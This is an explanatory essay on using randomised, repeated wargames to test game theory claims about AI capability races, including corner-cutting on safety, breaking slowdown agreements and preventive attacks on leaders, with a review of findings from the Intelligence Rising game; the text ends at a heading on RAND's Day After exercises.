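# Experimental wargames and escalation in AI capability races

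## Wargames, experiments and AI races: the background

An AI capability race is a contest between states or firms to reach more powerful AI before their rivals. Many people who write about such races expect contestants to cut safety work to go faster, break agreements on slowing down (defection), or attack a rival who is about to win (preventive attack), through sabotage, cyberattack or even open force. Experimental wargames are one way to test those expectations. Researchers put people into a simulated crisis, run it many times, randomly vary one feature between runs, and compare what the players do.

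Researchers run experimental wargames because the ordinary evidence is missing. Nobody has yet seen a race to very powerful AI end. Restraint is even harder to observe than conflict, because it usually leaves no event for a historian to count, as when a company's board decides to keep a safety test or a government shelves a plan to sabotage a foreign data centre. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the datasets that conflict scholars normally use. One codes 482 international crises between 1918 and 2016, and another lists states that threatened, displayed or used force against each other from 1816 to 2010. Both start from incidents that occurred, so they mostly miss rivalries that cooled before anyone made a threat. With historical data, researchers also cannot change one cause while holding the others constant, and for new military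 capabilities there are often no data at all.

As of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind. The restraints under discussion are mostly proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a US law that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The US and Chinese governments have put less in writing. Axios reported in September that the US had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. In November,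 Trump said that he and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Researchers can use a wargame to explore with people how these measures would fare once one side thought the other was about to pull ahead.

### What counts as a wargame

In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, the political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) recommend wargames for studying rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe. They define a wargame by four features: human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that limit their actions, and outcomes that follow from their choices. For example, a team that releases an untested model in the first round has to deal with the results in the second. Tecott (2022) points out in *Article Review 157*, a review of their paper, that the definition covers games about natural disasters or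 business. It therefore includes a contest between two AI companies, but not one between two language models, because that has no human players.

People outside academia use the term "wargame" more loosely. Schneider, one of the three who wrote the definition, told the Hoover Institution that it doesn't match what people have historically called a wargame, which ranges from officials talking around a table to board games, video games and military exercises that include a game. The narrow definition is useful here because it separates wargames from three other methods that can address the same problem. One example is whether the leaders of an AI company will skip a safety test when they learn that a rival has almost caught up.

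- In a survey experiment, several hundred people each read a short story about an AI company. Half read that the rival is a year behind, half that it is a month behind. Then they tick a box: run the test or skip it. The method is cheap and the researcher controls every word, but nobody reacts to the answer.
- In a laboratory economics game, two people sit at computers and choose "safe" or "fast", round after round, for money. The incentives are real and exact. But a formula fixes beforehand what speed is worth and how often an accident strikes, and the players may never see the words "artificial intelligence".
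- In a computer simulation, a programmer writes a rule for how a company reacts to a shrinking lead and runs it 100,000 times. The output shows what follows from the rule, and leaves open whether any real board would obey it.
- In a wargame, two teams of five spend an afternoon as the boards of rival companies. They have a budget, a test report with some worrying lines in it, and news of each other. They can skip the test. They can also poach staff, call the regulator, propose a merger or steal the other side's model, and the other side will respond.

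These methods have different weaknesses. Letchford and colleagues report that critics of formal and computer models object to the assumptions that actors are rational and know everything relevant. Survey experiments drop those assumptions, but respondents may miss the one sentence that differs between versions, or spend only thirty seconds on a grave decision. Wargames hold people's attention for longer and let them do things the researcher didn't expect. The merger in the last example matters because a survey with only two possible answers could not show whether teams under pressure tend to look for a deal instead of cutting corners.

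Lin-Greenberg and colleagues expect wargames to have greater ecological validity than other methods, where ecological validity is the extent to which behaviour under test conditions mirrors behaviour in the real world. Their reasons are that wargames are more immersive, the players are often closer to real decision-makers, and players interact and face the consequences of their own decisions. Tecott accepts this reasoning but argues that a wargame could be more lifelike than a survey and still not lifelike enough, and that it is a leap to suppose that players think as policymakers would with millions of lives at stake. Because wargames are expensive, Tecott also advises against using them on questions for which real-world data are readily available. There are few such data on AI races, so this objection does not apply to them.

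### What makes a game an experiment

Most wargames are exploratory. Their organisers want to generate ideas or train the players, and they run the game only once or a few times. Letchford and colleagues cite a tabletop exercise on an AI arms race by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. Such a game can raise a possibility that nobody had considered, but it cannot show what caused the players to act as they did, because there is no second game that differs in only one feature to compare it with.

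An invented example shows what the experiment adds. A researcher recruits 40 teams to play the board of an AI company and gives them all the same briefing except for one line. The 20 teams in the treatment group read that a rival will match the company's best model in one month, while the 20 in the control group read that the rival will take twelve months. The researcher uses a shuffled list to assign teams to the groups. Suppose 12 of the treatment teams (60%) skip the safety test, compared with 6 of the control teams (30%).

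The shuffle, or random assignment, lets us read the result causally. Some teams are more reckless than others, and some know more about AI. If the researcher had let teams choose their briefing, the reckless ones might have mostly chosen the same one. Shuffling spreads such differences over both groups by chance alone, including differences that nobody thought to measure. That leaves two explanations for the gap of 30 percentage points, the briefing and chance. If the briefing made no difference to any team, a shuffle of these 40 teams would still give a gap of 30 points or more, in either direction, about one time in nine. The result is therefore only suggestive, and most researchers would want to run more teams before they believed it.

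The study has 200 participants in 40 teams of five, but only 40 units of randomisation, because the researcher randomly assigned teams rather than individuals. The members of each team argue for an hour and vote together, so they produce one decision. If the teams played against each other in pairs, with one briefing for each pair, the unit would be the whole game and the count would fall to 20, since what one team does depends on what its opponent did.

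Internal validity is the extent to which the treatment caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment protects it at the start, but a careless organiser can still undermine it during play. For example, the person running the one-month games might speak faster and keep looking at the clock, so that the teams respond to the organiser's hurry, or the one-month briefing might also call the rival "aggressive". To guard against such problems, Letchford and colleagues ask designers to change one variable at a time, limit contact between experimenters and players, record moves automatically where possible, and offer options that go against the hypothesis as well as options that fit it. If a game offers only hostile moves, its results will show hostility even if the players would have preferred something else.

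External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, treatments, outcomes and settings. In the example, the players might be students, the company is fictional, and no real jobs or cities are at stake. Even an experiment with excellent internal validity can be a poor guide to what happens in a real boardroom. Rich detail and free play make a game feel more real, but they also let more things differ between runs, which makes internal validity harder to achieve.

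Umpires make this conflict sharper. In a traditional wargame, a group of expert umpires, called the white cell or the control team, uses its judgement to decide what happens when, for example, a team launches a cyberattack. (This use of "control" has nothing to do with a control group.) Different umpires may rule differently on the same move, so two runs are never quite the same game. Tecott adds that umpires work under time pressure, often with teaching aims of their own, and sometimes push a game where they want it to go. Replacing them with fixed rules makes runs comparable, but then only moves the researcher foresaw can have effects.

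### From Cold War games to repeatable ones

According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematics and social science divisions of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that helped to lay the foundations of nuclear strategy, created the first political-military simulations in the early 1950s. The paper reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Nobody had randomly assigned players to the two games, so the difference could have come from training, temperament or anything else that set the two exercises apart.

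Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, noted that people still found it odd for grown men to play such games, though universities, government and the military colleges had begun to take an interest. In 1964, the Air Force chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the CIA took part in the two Sigma games on Vietnam. Both games escalated as each side answered the other's last move with a slightly harsher one. Schneider says in the Hoover Institution interview that the games correctly predicted that American involvement would be long, expensive and not very effective, and is puzzled that the officials still recommended the same policies afterward.

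That record is impressive, but it is hard to say what made the forecast accurate. The control team decided how well the bombing worked and how the public reacted, so the forecast may have come as much from the umpires' expertise as from the players' actions. The Hoover Institution archive describes two American crisis games of 1966 about a Chinese nuclear threat to Indian cities, with 95 players in 13 teams, including the control team. Those numbers are respectable even now, but the games were not experiments. The organisers wanted to educate officials and try out contingency plans. A single game could still influence policy. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, writes that Proud Prophet, a 1983 US wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, contributed to a shift away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

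A more scientific line of work developed in universities around the Inter-Nation Simulation, a project of the political scientist Harold Guetzkow that used human players and written operating rules to represent the international system. *Some systemic effects of the spread of nuclear weapons technology* (Brody, 1963) used simulation to study a world with many nuclear powers. It was an early attempt to examine experimentally what happens when a dangerous capability spreads, which makes it an ancestor of AI race games. It applies to AI only by analogy, because Brody studied nuclear weapons held by nations, whereas AI companies are themselves competitors and the capability they compete over keeps changing.

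The Inter-Nation Simulation also prompted a debate about how much repeated runs should agree. C. F. Hermann, who studied how to validate such games, had proposed that a sound simulation should give much the same result whenever it starts from the same conditions. Thorson (1974), in *The Inter-Nation Simulation Project*, disagreed, arguing that results will vary with human players and that measuring this variation may be the point of the exercise. Thorson's example was the outbreak of the First World War, which other researchers had tried to reproduce with the simulation. If the true probability of that chain of events was 0.3, a simulation that produced it every time would match history but overstate how likely it was. Similarly, if a game about AI ends in sabotage once, we learn that players can reach that outcome, but estimating how often they do takes many runs. Thorson also judged that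 nobody had established the Inter-Nation Simulation's validity well enough for policymakers to rely on it heavily.

Running a game many times was slow and expensive in 1974, but it had become much cheaper by 2018. In December of that year, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) called for a change of method in *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science*. They argued that simple game-building software and cheap cloud computing would let researchers put large numbers of people through the same game and collect datasets big enough for statistical analysis that others could repeat. Several of them later helped build SIGNAL, an online and tabletop game about nuclear-armed states. Letchford and colleagues acknowledge that, to get a larger dataset, they gave up the battlefield realism of a tactical wargame and the contact with professional policymakers that a seminar game often provides.

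## Turning claims about AI races into hypotheses

Researchers can't work out from a claim as vague as "AI races are dangerous" what to change between games. A hypothesis for an experimental wargame has three parts: a treatment (the fact that differs between games), an outcome (a choice that the researcher can record) and a predicted direction. For example, "Boards that can see their rivals' progress will spend less on safety than boards that cannot" has all three parts and could turn out to be false.

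A hypothesis is most useful when someone has good reason to predict the opposite. Nearly everyone expects a board to get nervous when a rival is close, so a game that confirmed this would change few minds. Several writers on AI races disagree about less obvious things, and they have set out their assumptions as equations or numbered premises. Their models show only what rational players would do if they cared only about the quantities in the equations, and a game designer can consider varying each of those quantities.

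### Racing, and what rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of corner-cutting, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

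A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ is how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, the teams' capabilities are usually far apart, and dropping a few precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal and end up taking no precautions.

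Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. As one would expect, they find that the race gets safer when skill matters more, when enmity falls and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself.

Suppose two teams compete with e = 1 and µ = 2. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

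- 0 when no team knows any capability. Each team has an even chance of winning. If it shaved a little off its safety, the extra chance of winning would only just make up for the extra risk in the races it was going to win anyway, so full safety is stable.
- 1/3 when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams gamble: a team with capability x sets its safety at x/2, so one that draws 0.5 accepts a 75% risk of disaster if it wins.
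- 5/12 when every team knows every capability. The stronger team always wins, but how safely it does so depends on its lead.

With full knowledge, a team that leads by 0.3 has a reason to cut safety. If it kept its safety at 0.5, the other team could overtake by dropping just below 0.2. The other team would then have an almost 20% chance of building a working AI, whereas it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. To remove that incentive, the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

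The order of the three cases depends on e and µ, however. With both at 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, about 78% when they know only about themselves and about 67% when they know everything. Teams are still safest when they know nothing, but knowing only about themselves is now worse than knowing everything. With five teams, and e and µ back at 1 and 2, the risk is 60% with no knowledge and about 67% in the other two cases. A researcher who wants to detect an effect of information should therefore start with two teams, because with five the risk is high whatever the teams know.

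An experiment could give each team a capability score and vary who sees it. In one group of games no team sees any scores, in another each team sees only its own, and in a third every team sees all of them. The main outcome would be the winning team's safety level, since only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in the model, and an average over all teams could hide the effect of information. The games with hidden scores may be more realistic than they seem. Armstrong and colleagues think AI research was close to that condition in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was.

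*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has since reached nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI at every moment, while safety research advances at a constant rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and "pacing" is, meaning that the leader pauses to let safety research catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be an equilibrium. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them a fixed time later, because a firm that abandons pacing can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

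The models differ in whether competitors can respond to each other. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can be tempted to take more risk when they learn about a rival, but they can't use what they learn to hold the rival back. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond to what they see. The same briefing might therefore make players more reckless in a game with a single decision and more careful in a game with ten rounds, and a researcher who ran only one of these formats would draw the wrong general lesson. The delay in the 2026 model holds back profits and risk as well as news, so a game based on it should delay only the news if it is meant to test secrecy.

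### Defection, and when a promise to slow down holds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the choice between restraint and defection for two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability x, which is less than one half.

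A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average from its better chance of being first, and loses c. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept to the baseline. If c is greater, the race is a coordination game, in which both keeping to the baseline and both accelerating are stable outcomes.

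Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. The gain from breaking away is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so c = 1 and c = 3 fall on opposite sides of the line. A country's expected payoffs are:

| What the countries do | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, its rival does not | 7 | 5 |
| Its rival accelerates, it does not | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

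At c = 1, a country gets 7 instead of 6 by breaking the agreement if its rival keeps it, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival breaks it. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 5. At c = 3, a country that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat, because it would get 5 instead of 6. But it must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep the agreement. Below that, the risk of getting only 1 outweighs the benefit of restraint.

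The model predicts that inspections will reduce cheating only when an accident would be severe. At c = 3, aSevere accident, a nervous country should cooperate once it has proof that its rival has held back. At c = 1, a mild one, the same proof should make no difference in a single decision, because the country still gains by cheating. A researcher can test this with four versions of a game, in which the accident is either mild or severe and reliable inspectors are either present or absent. If inspectors reduce cheating equally in both cases, players are responding to something the model leaves out, such as a dislike of betraying people who kept their word.

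Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country can then threaten to accelerate forever if the other cheats even once. With the numbers above, and no other returns before AGI arrives, their condition for this threat to work reduces to c > 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that a round passes without AGI. So even at c = 1, an agreement can last if the chance of AGI in each round is below 50%. If players believe that AGI is imminent, punishment comes too late to deter cheating. A wargame could test this by giving teams either a 10% or a 60% chance of AGI each round and recording whether they break the agreement. The threat also works only if cheating can be detected, which is why the RAND paper puts so much weight on verification.

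Repeated play does not promote cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, begins with a single decision by the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Repeated play makes the instability worse, and conditions for cooperation appear only after Root adds accumulating risks that threaten both countries. Abraham and colleagues let players choose only between two speeds, so the difference in available moves may explain part of the disagreement. A wargame that lets teams sabotage each other tests a different theory from one that only lets them speed up.

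*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses states' self-interest to challenge opponents of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything). These opponents often accept that a race could end in catastrophe but say each state would still gain by continuing. The paper models two states that can each pause, which it assumes is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. It measures the harm from a catastrophe, C, against the value of a safe win, which it sets at 1. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues allow C to exceed 1, so losing control of an AI can be worse than losing the race.

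For two equally capable states in a contest where the loser gets nothing and speed strongly affects who wins, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other doesn't. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 when states are less certain that speed will bring victory. A pause can therefore be rational even if the catastrophe would fall short of extinction, but a state has to consider it much worse than losing the race.

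When one state is well ahead, the model has another outcome in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. A game needs unequal teams to reveal this pattern, and the researcher has to report results for the two roles separately.

Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is getting closer. People can call something a grave risk without ranking it above defeat by a rival, and nobody has asked heads of government how high they think the cost is. In a wargame, the researcher can write the cost into the briefing and ask the players afterward how much they believed it.

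### Preventive attack and mutual assured AI malfunction

A state that fears losing the race can also try to stop the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that this threat already deters the great powers from bidding for sole control of superintelligence. In their account, each state expects its rivals to sabotage such a bid, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

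Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three premises. For simplicity, the United States is the leader and China the attacker here, though the logic would apply to other pairs of rivals.

The first premise is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. Delaney puts the probability of this at about 70%. An AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and Chinese intelligence would probably notice in time. But even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon of a country determined to keep some, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence at all.

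The next premise is that this fear leads China to attack seriously enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney lists possible attacks in order of severity: cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear detonations. China has a strong motive, because nothing could hold the United States to a promise of good behaviour once it had become unstoppable. But China may fear retaliation, or may expect to copy American advances quickly enough to stay close. There is also no obvious moment to act, as the United States could expand its training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies to this last objection that vague threats can also deter, and that a small first attack shows what China will not tolerate. The estimate for this premise is about 60%.

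The last condition is that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Most Americans would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate the world, and China might offer to slow down too. But American leaders may think China is bluffing, move the work into hardened underground sites, or refuse to look weak. Delaney again puts the probability that the United States backs down at about 60%.

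Each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, so the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, and adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39%, while subtracting ten would lower it to 15%. The breakdown is more useful to a game designer than the total. The designer can put the belief in the first premise into the briefing as a treatment. The attack and the other side's response are outcomes, so people have to play both countries. If the American team only followed a script, the researcher would have decided the answer to the third premise in advance.

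Other critics object to the strategy as well as the forecast. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

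This leads to a practical disagreement about data centres. Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can reach their target, so Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centres far from cities and making them more transparent to other states. Delaney notes that a supporter of this strategy would even avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. Supporters of resilience instead want scattered, hardened sites with backups, so that an attack is not worth the trouble. Both sides could be partly right, because hardened sites might discourage the laggard from attacking but also encourage the leader to race. A game that varies the chance of a successful strike should therefore record what both teams do.

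#### Which beliefs make an attack likely

In RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios and judged war unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a state was relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps that conclusion. It conflicts with the view in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the danger to a leading project comes from the states behind it.

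The RAND analysis uses four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to passages from the study that Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The risk is lower if AI spreads slowly through the economy and the military, because a state that is behind has time to catch up.

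Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, concludes that the better government advisers persuade leaders that AGI will be powerful, the more tempting an attack may become. A wargame can test this directly by having an adviser tell half the teams that AGI will transform military power within months, and the other half that it will spread over a decade like earlier technologies. Each half can then be split between a brief and a lasting first-mover advantage. Of the resulting four groups, the RAND study predicts the most attacks in the one where the change is fast and the advantage lasts.

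If attacks are as rare as claimed, recording only whether a team attacked could leave very few cases to compare. Delaney's list of attacks suggests a better measure, the most severe action a team orders. This would capture a team's move from doing nothing to a cyberattack, before anyone launches a missile.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Kreps and Brundage disagree about the speed of AGI development in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, sees the main danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She argues that progress in AI is harder to observe than a missile stockpile because it happens in private code and computing clusters, and that states assume the worst when they cannot tell what a rival has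 or what it is for. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow misread each other through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, reaching AGI sooner would shorten the dangerous period, and AGI could then help leaders forecast how a rival would react to a sanction or a blockade.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks the race is dangerous because of its pace. The written policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors weakened theirs. Brundage also reports that outside testers in 2025 typically had days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He acknowledges that some of that change came from better testing procedures, so the change is only suggestive evidence of corner-cutting. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to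 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027.

Kreps and Brundage disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kreps worries mostly about states misjudging each other, and Brundage about developers skipping precautions. A fast race could reduce hostile moves between governments while increasing accidents. Kreps's proposal also combines speed with transparency, including published test results and visible use of computing power, but a race could have one without the other. Kreps concedes that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that hides it.

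A game should therefore vary the speed and visibility of progress separately. If Kreps is right, teams should make the fewest hostile moves when progress is fast and visible. Brundage's argument implies that they will skip more safety tests whenever progress is fast, whether or not it is visible. In another version, players could decide what to disclose, and researchers could record whether teams reveal less under time pressure. If they do, racing teams would find it hard to achieve the fast, visible progress that Kreps recommends.

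### Beliefs a game can vary and facts it cannot settle

Some disputes about AI races concern what AGI will be able to do. Wargames cannot settle these, because the game's designer decides what AGI can do. For example, James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the same collection, argues that AGI will not let any state safely disarm a nuclear rival, while Hendrycks and colleagues think that it might give one state a monopoly on power. Wargames also cannot show whether being first will bring a lasting advantage, a judgement that participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise wanted the US government to be able to make quickly.

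A game can still show what people do when they believe such a thing. Karl Mueller, who also wrote for the collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike were possible. The table lists six disputed claims and marks the one that no wargame can test.

| Disputed claim | Who expects what | Fact to vary | Choice to record | Can a game test it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
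| Knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous | Armstrong and colleagues: yes. Fudenberg and Koh: hidden progress makes restraint harder | Whether teams learn of each other's progress at once, late or never | Safety level of the winning team | Yes |
| States will keep to a pause if a catastrophe would cost them enough | Roussel and colleagues: yes. Opponents of a moratorium: each state still gains by racing | Cost of a catastrophe, and whether inspectors confirm that the rival has paused | Whether each team keeps to the pause | Yes |
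| The state that is behind is the likelier attacker | Hendrycks and colleagues: rivals will sabotage a leader's bid for dominance. Burdette and Demelash: a state defending a monopoly is likelier to attack | Whether a team holds the only AGI or faces a rival about to get it | Most severe attack that the team orders | Yes |
| Data centres that are hard to attack make a race safer | Frelinger and Mueller: resilience reduces the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues: the threat of sabotage keeps leaders in check | Chance that a strike on a data centre succeeds | Attacks by the team behind, and acceleration by the team ahead | Yes |
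| A faster race is more stable | Kreps: yes, if progress is visible. Brundage: no, speed leads to cut corners | Speed and visibility of progress, separately | Hostile moves, and safety tests skipped | Yes, for the period before AGI |
| The first state to reach AGI will gain a lasting, decisive advantage | Hendrycks and colleagues: it might. Fearon: nuclear weapons would still protect its rivals | Only the players' belief in the advantage | Attacks and broken agreements that follow from the belief | **No**: a game tests the effect of the belief, not its truth |

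## What AI race games without random assignment have found

Researchers have been running games about AI races since the late 2010s. Most of these games were exploratory, but they could still reveal moves that theorists had left out. In most mathematical models of AI races, a team that has fallen behind can cut safety, speed up or attack. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, players found that it can also steal the leader's work. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that the theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events in the game. An experiment that left out theft would make a lead safer than these players found it to be.

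Practitioners writing in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, reviewed wargames labelled analytic and found that most had too few control games for a proper comparison. They attributed the small number of runs to limited resources.

### How a game of Intelligence Rising works

A typical game has 8 to 12 players in four teams: the US and Chinese governments, and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn stands for two years and goes like this:

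1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team commits to at most two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret, and no team knows what the others have chosen for that turn.
3. The facilitator decides what happens to all the teams at once, using dice and each team's scores for soft power, military power, cyber power and money.

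AI research in the game follows a chart that the designers drew in advance. The chart has four levels and two lanes, one for language and models of the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and error. The top level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. To unsettle the players, the designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. To their chagrin, the fast version turned out closer to the truth than their own estimates.

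New AI products create problems such as disinformation, and a global stability score drops when nobody deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. When a team deploys a top-level system, a dice roll decides whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy one on the same final turn. Each then rolls separately, and a single failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If two teams each have an 80% chance of building a safe system, the chance that both succeed is 64%. Armstrong and colleagues' model has a single winner, so it does not include this risk.

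### What the facilitators remember

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their findings from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The three people who ran the games had helped create the game and later co-wrote the paper. After each game they were supposed to fill in a form about what had happened, but they did so for 17 of the 43. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. At least about 15 games therefore have neither a form nor a report, and for these the facilitators had to rely on memories up to four years old.

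A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators their own forms to reread. Each facilitator then made a separate list of recurring events, and the three sorted their lists into groups together. Making separate lists reduced the risk that one person's opinion would dominate, but the three had been swapping lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

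Nobody coded the moves of each game, so the paper reports how often things happened in words rather than counts. This matters most for the finding about war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write in their summary that races "often" end with the losing side using military action to stop the winner, and in their detailed list that the losing side attacks in "quite a few games". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), an article about the game, says "sometimes". One reader might take these phrases to mean 8 of the 43 games, and another 30.

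The table lists six of the patterns, with a feature of the game that may have helped to produce each one.

| Pattern | How often, in the facilitators' words | What may have helped to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The team that is behind attacks to stop the leader | "Quite a few games" | The game is about to end, so the attacker won't have to live with the results for long |
| Someone breaks an agreement to slow down or work together | "Usually", in the few games with an agreement | The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply or cheat |
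| Governments respond to AI's problems too late | "Usually" | The designers let companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Nationalising an AI company is easier in China | A general rule | US teams have to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or in court |
| China is more responsible about safety than the US | "Typically" | Most players came from Europe and the US and had to imagine how China would act |
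| Several teams reach top-level AI together | "Often" | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that everyone may use |

Two of these are hardly findings, because they follow from the game's design. If the facilitator makes nationalisation harder for the American team, it will happen less often in America. The design also made governments slow. Gruetzemacher and colleagues are open about this, but a reader who sees only their list of conclusions could mistake these assumptions for results.

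The broken agreements tended to come in the closing minutes, after hurried negotiations. This roughly matches Abraham and colleagues' model, in which there is no time left to punish a cheat once AGI is close. But players in any game with a known last turn have the same reason to cheat at the end. The secret question may also suggest cheating to teams that had never considered it, since they have to say whether they want to cheat.

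The attacks by losing teams seem to support Hendrycks and colleagues over Burdette and Demelash, but the game can't show who is right. Play normally ends once a team deploys top-level AI, before that team has a chance to hold and defend a monopoly.

The facilitators also noticed that in many games, rivals attacked the leading team even though it had done careful safety work, because they expected the winner's AI to impose the winner's values on everyone. This persuaded the facilitators that a treaty guaranteeing each side's independence is critical if one system is going to dominate. They even grew more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. They say they don't know what would stop the winner from breaking the treaty afterward. An experimenter could test whether such a guarantee reduces attacks by including it in half the games, keeping the AI equally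 safe in all of them, and comparing the number of attacks.

The facilitators also observed that a build-up of military power seemed to unsettle games less than a build-up of cyber power. They suggest that this is because players can see an army growing, whereas a team can build up its hacking tools in private. That would fit Kreps's view that visible progress is less dangerous. However, the facilitators also noticed that players regarded hacking as a smaller breach of international norms than the use of force, so the two kinds of power differ in more than visibility.

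### RAND's Day After exercises

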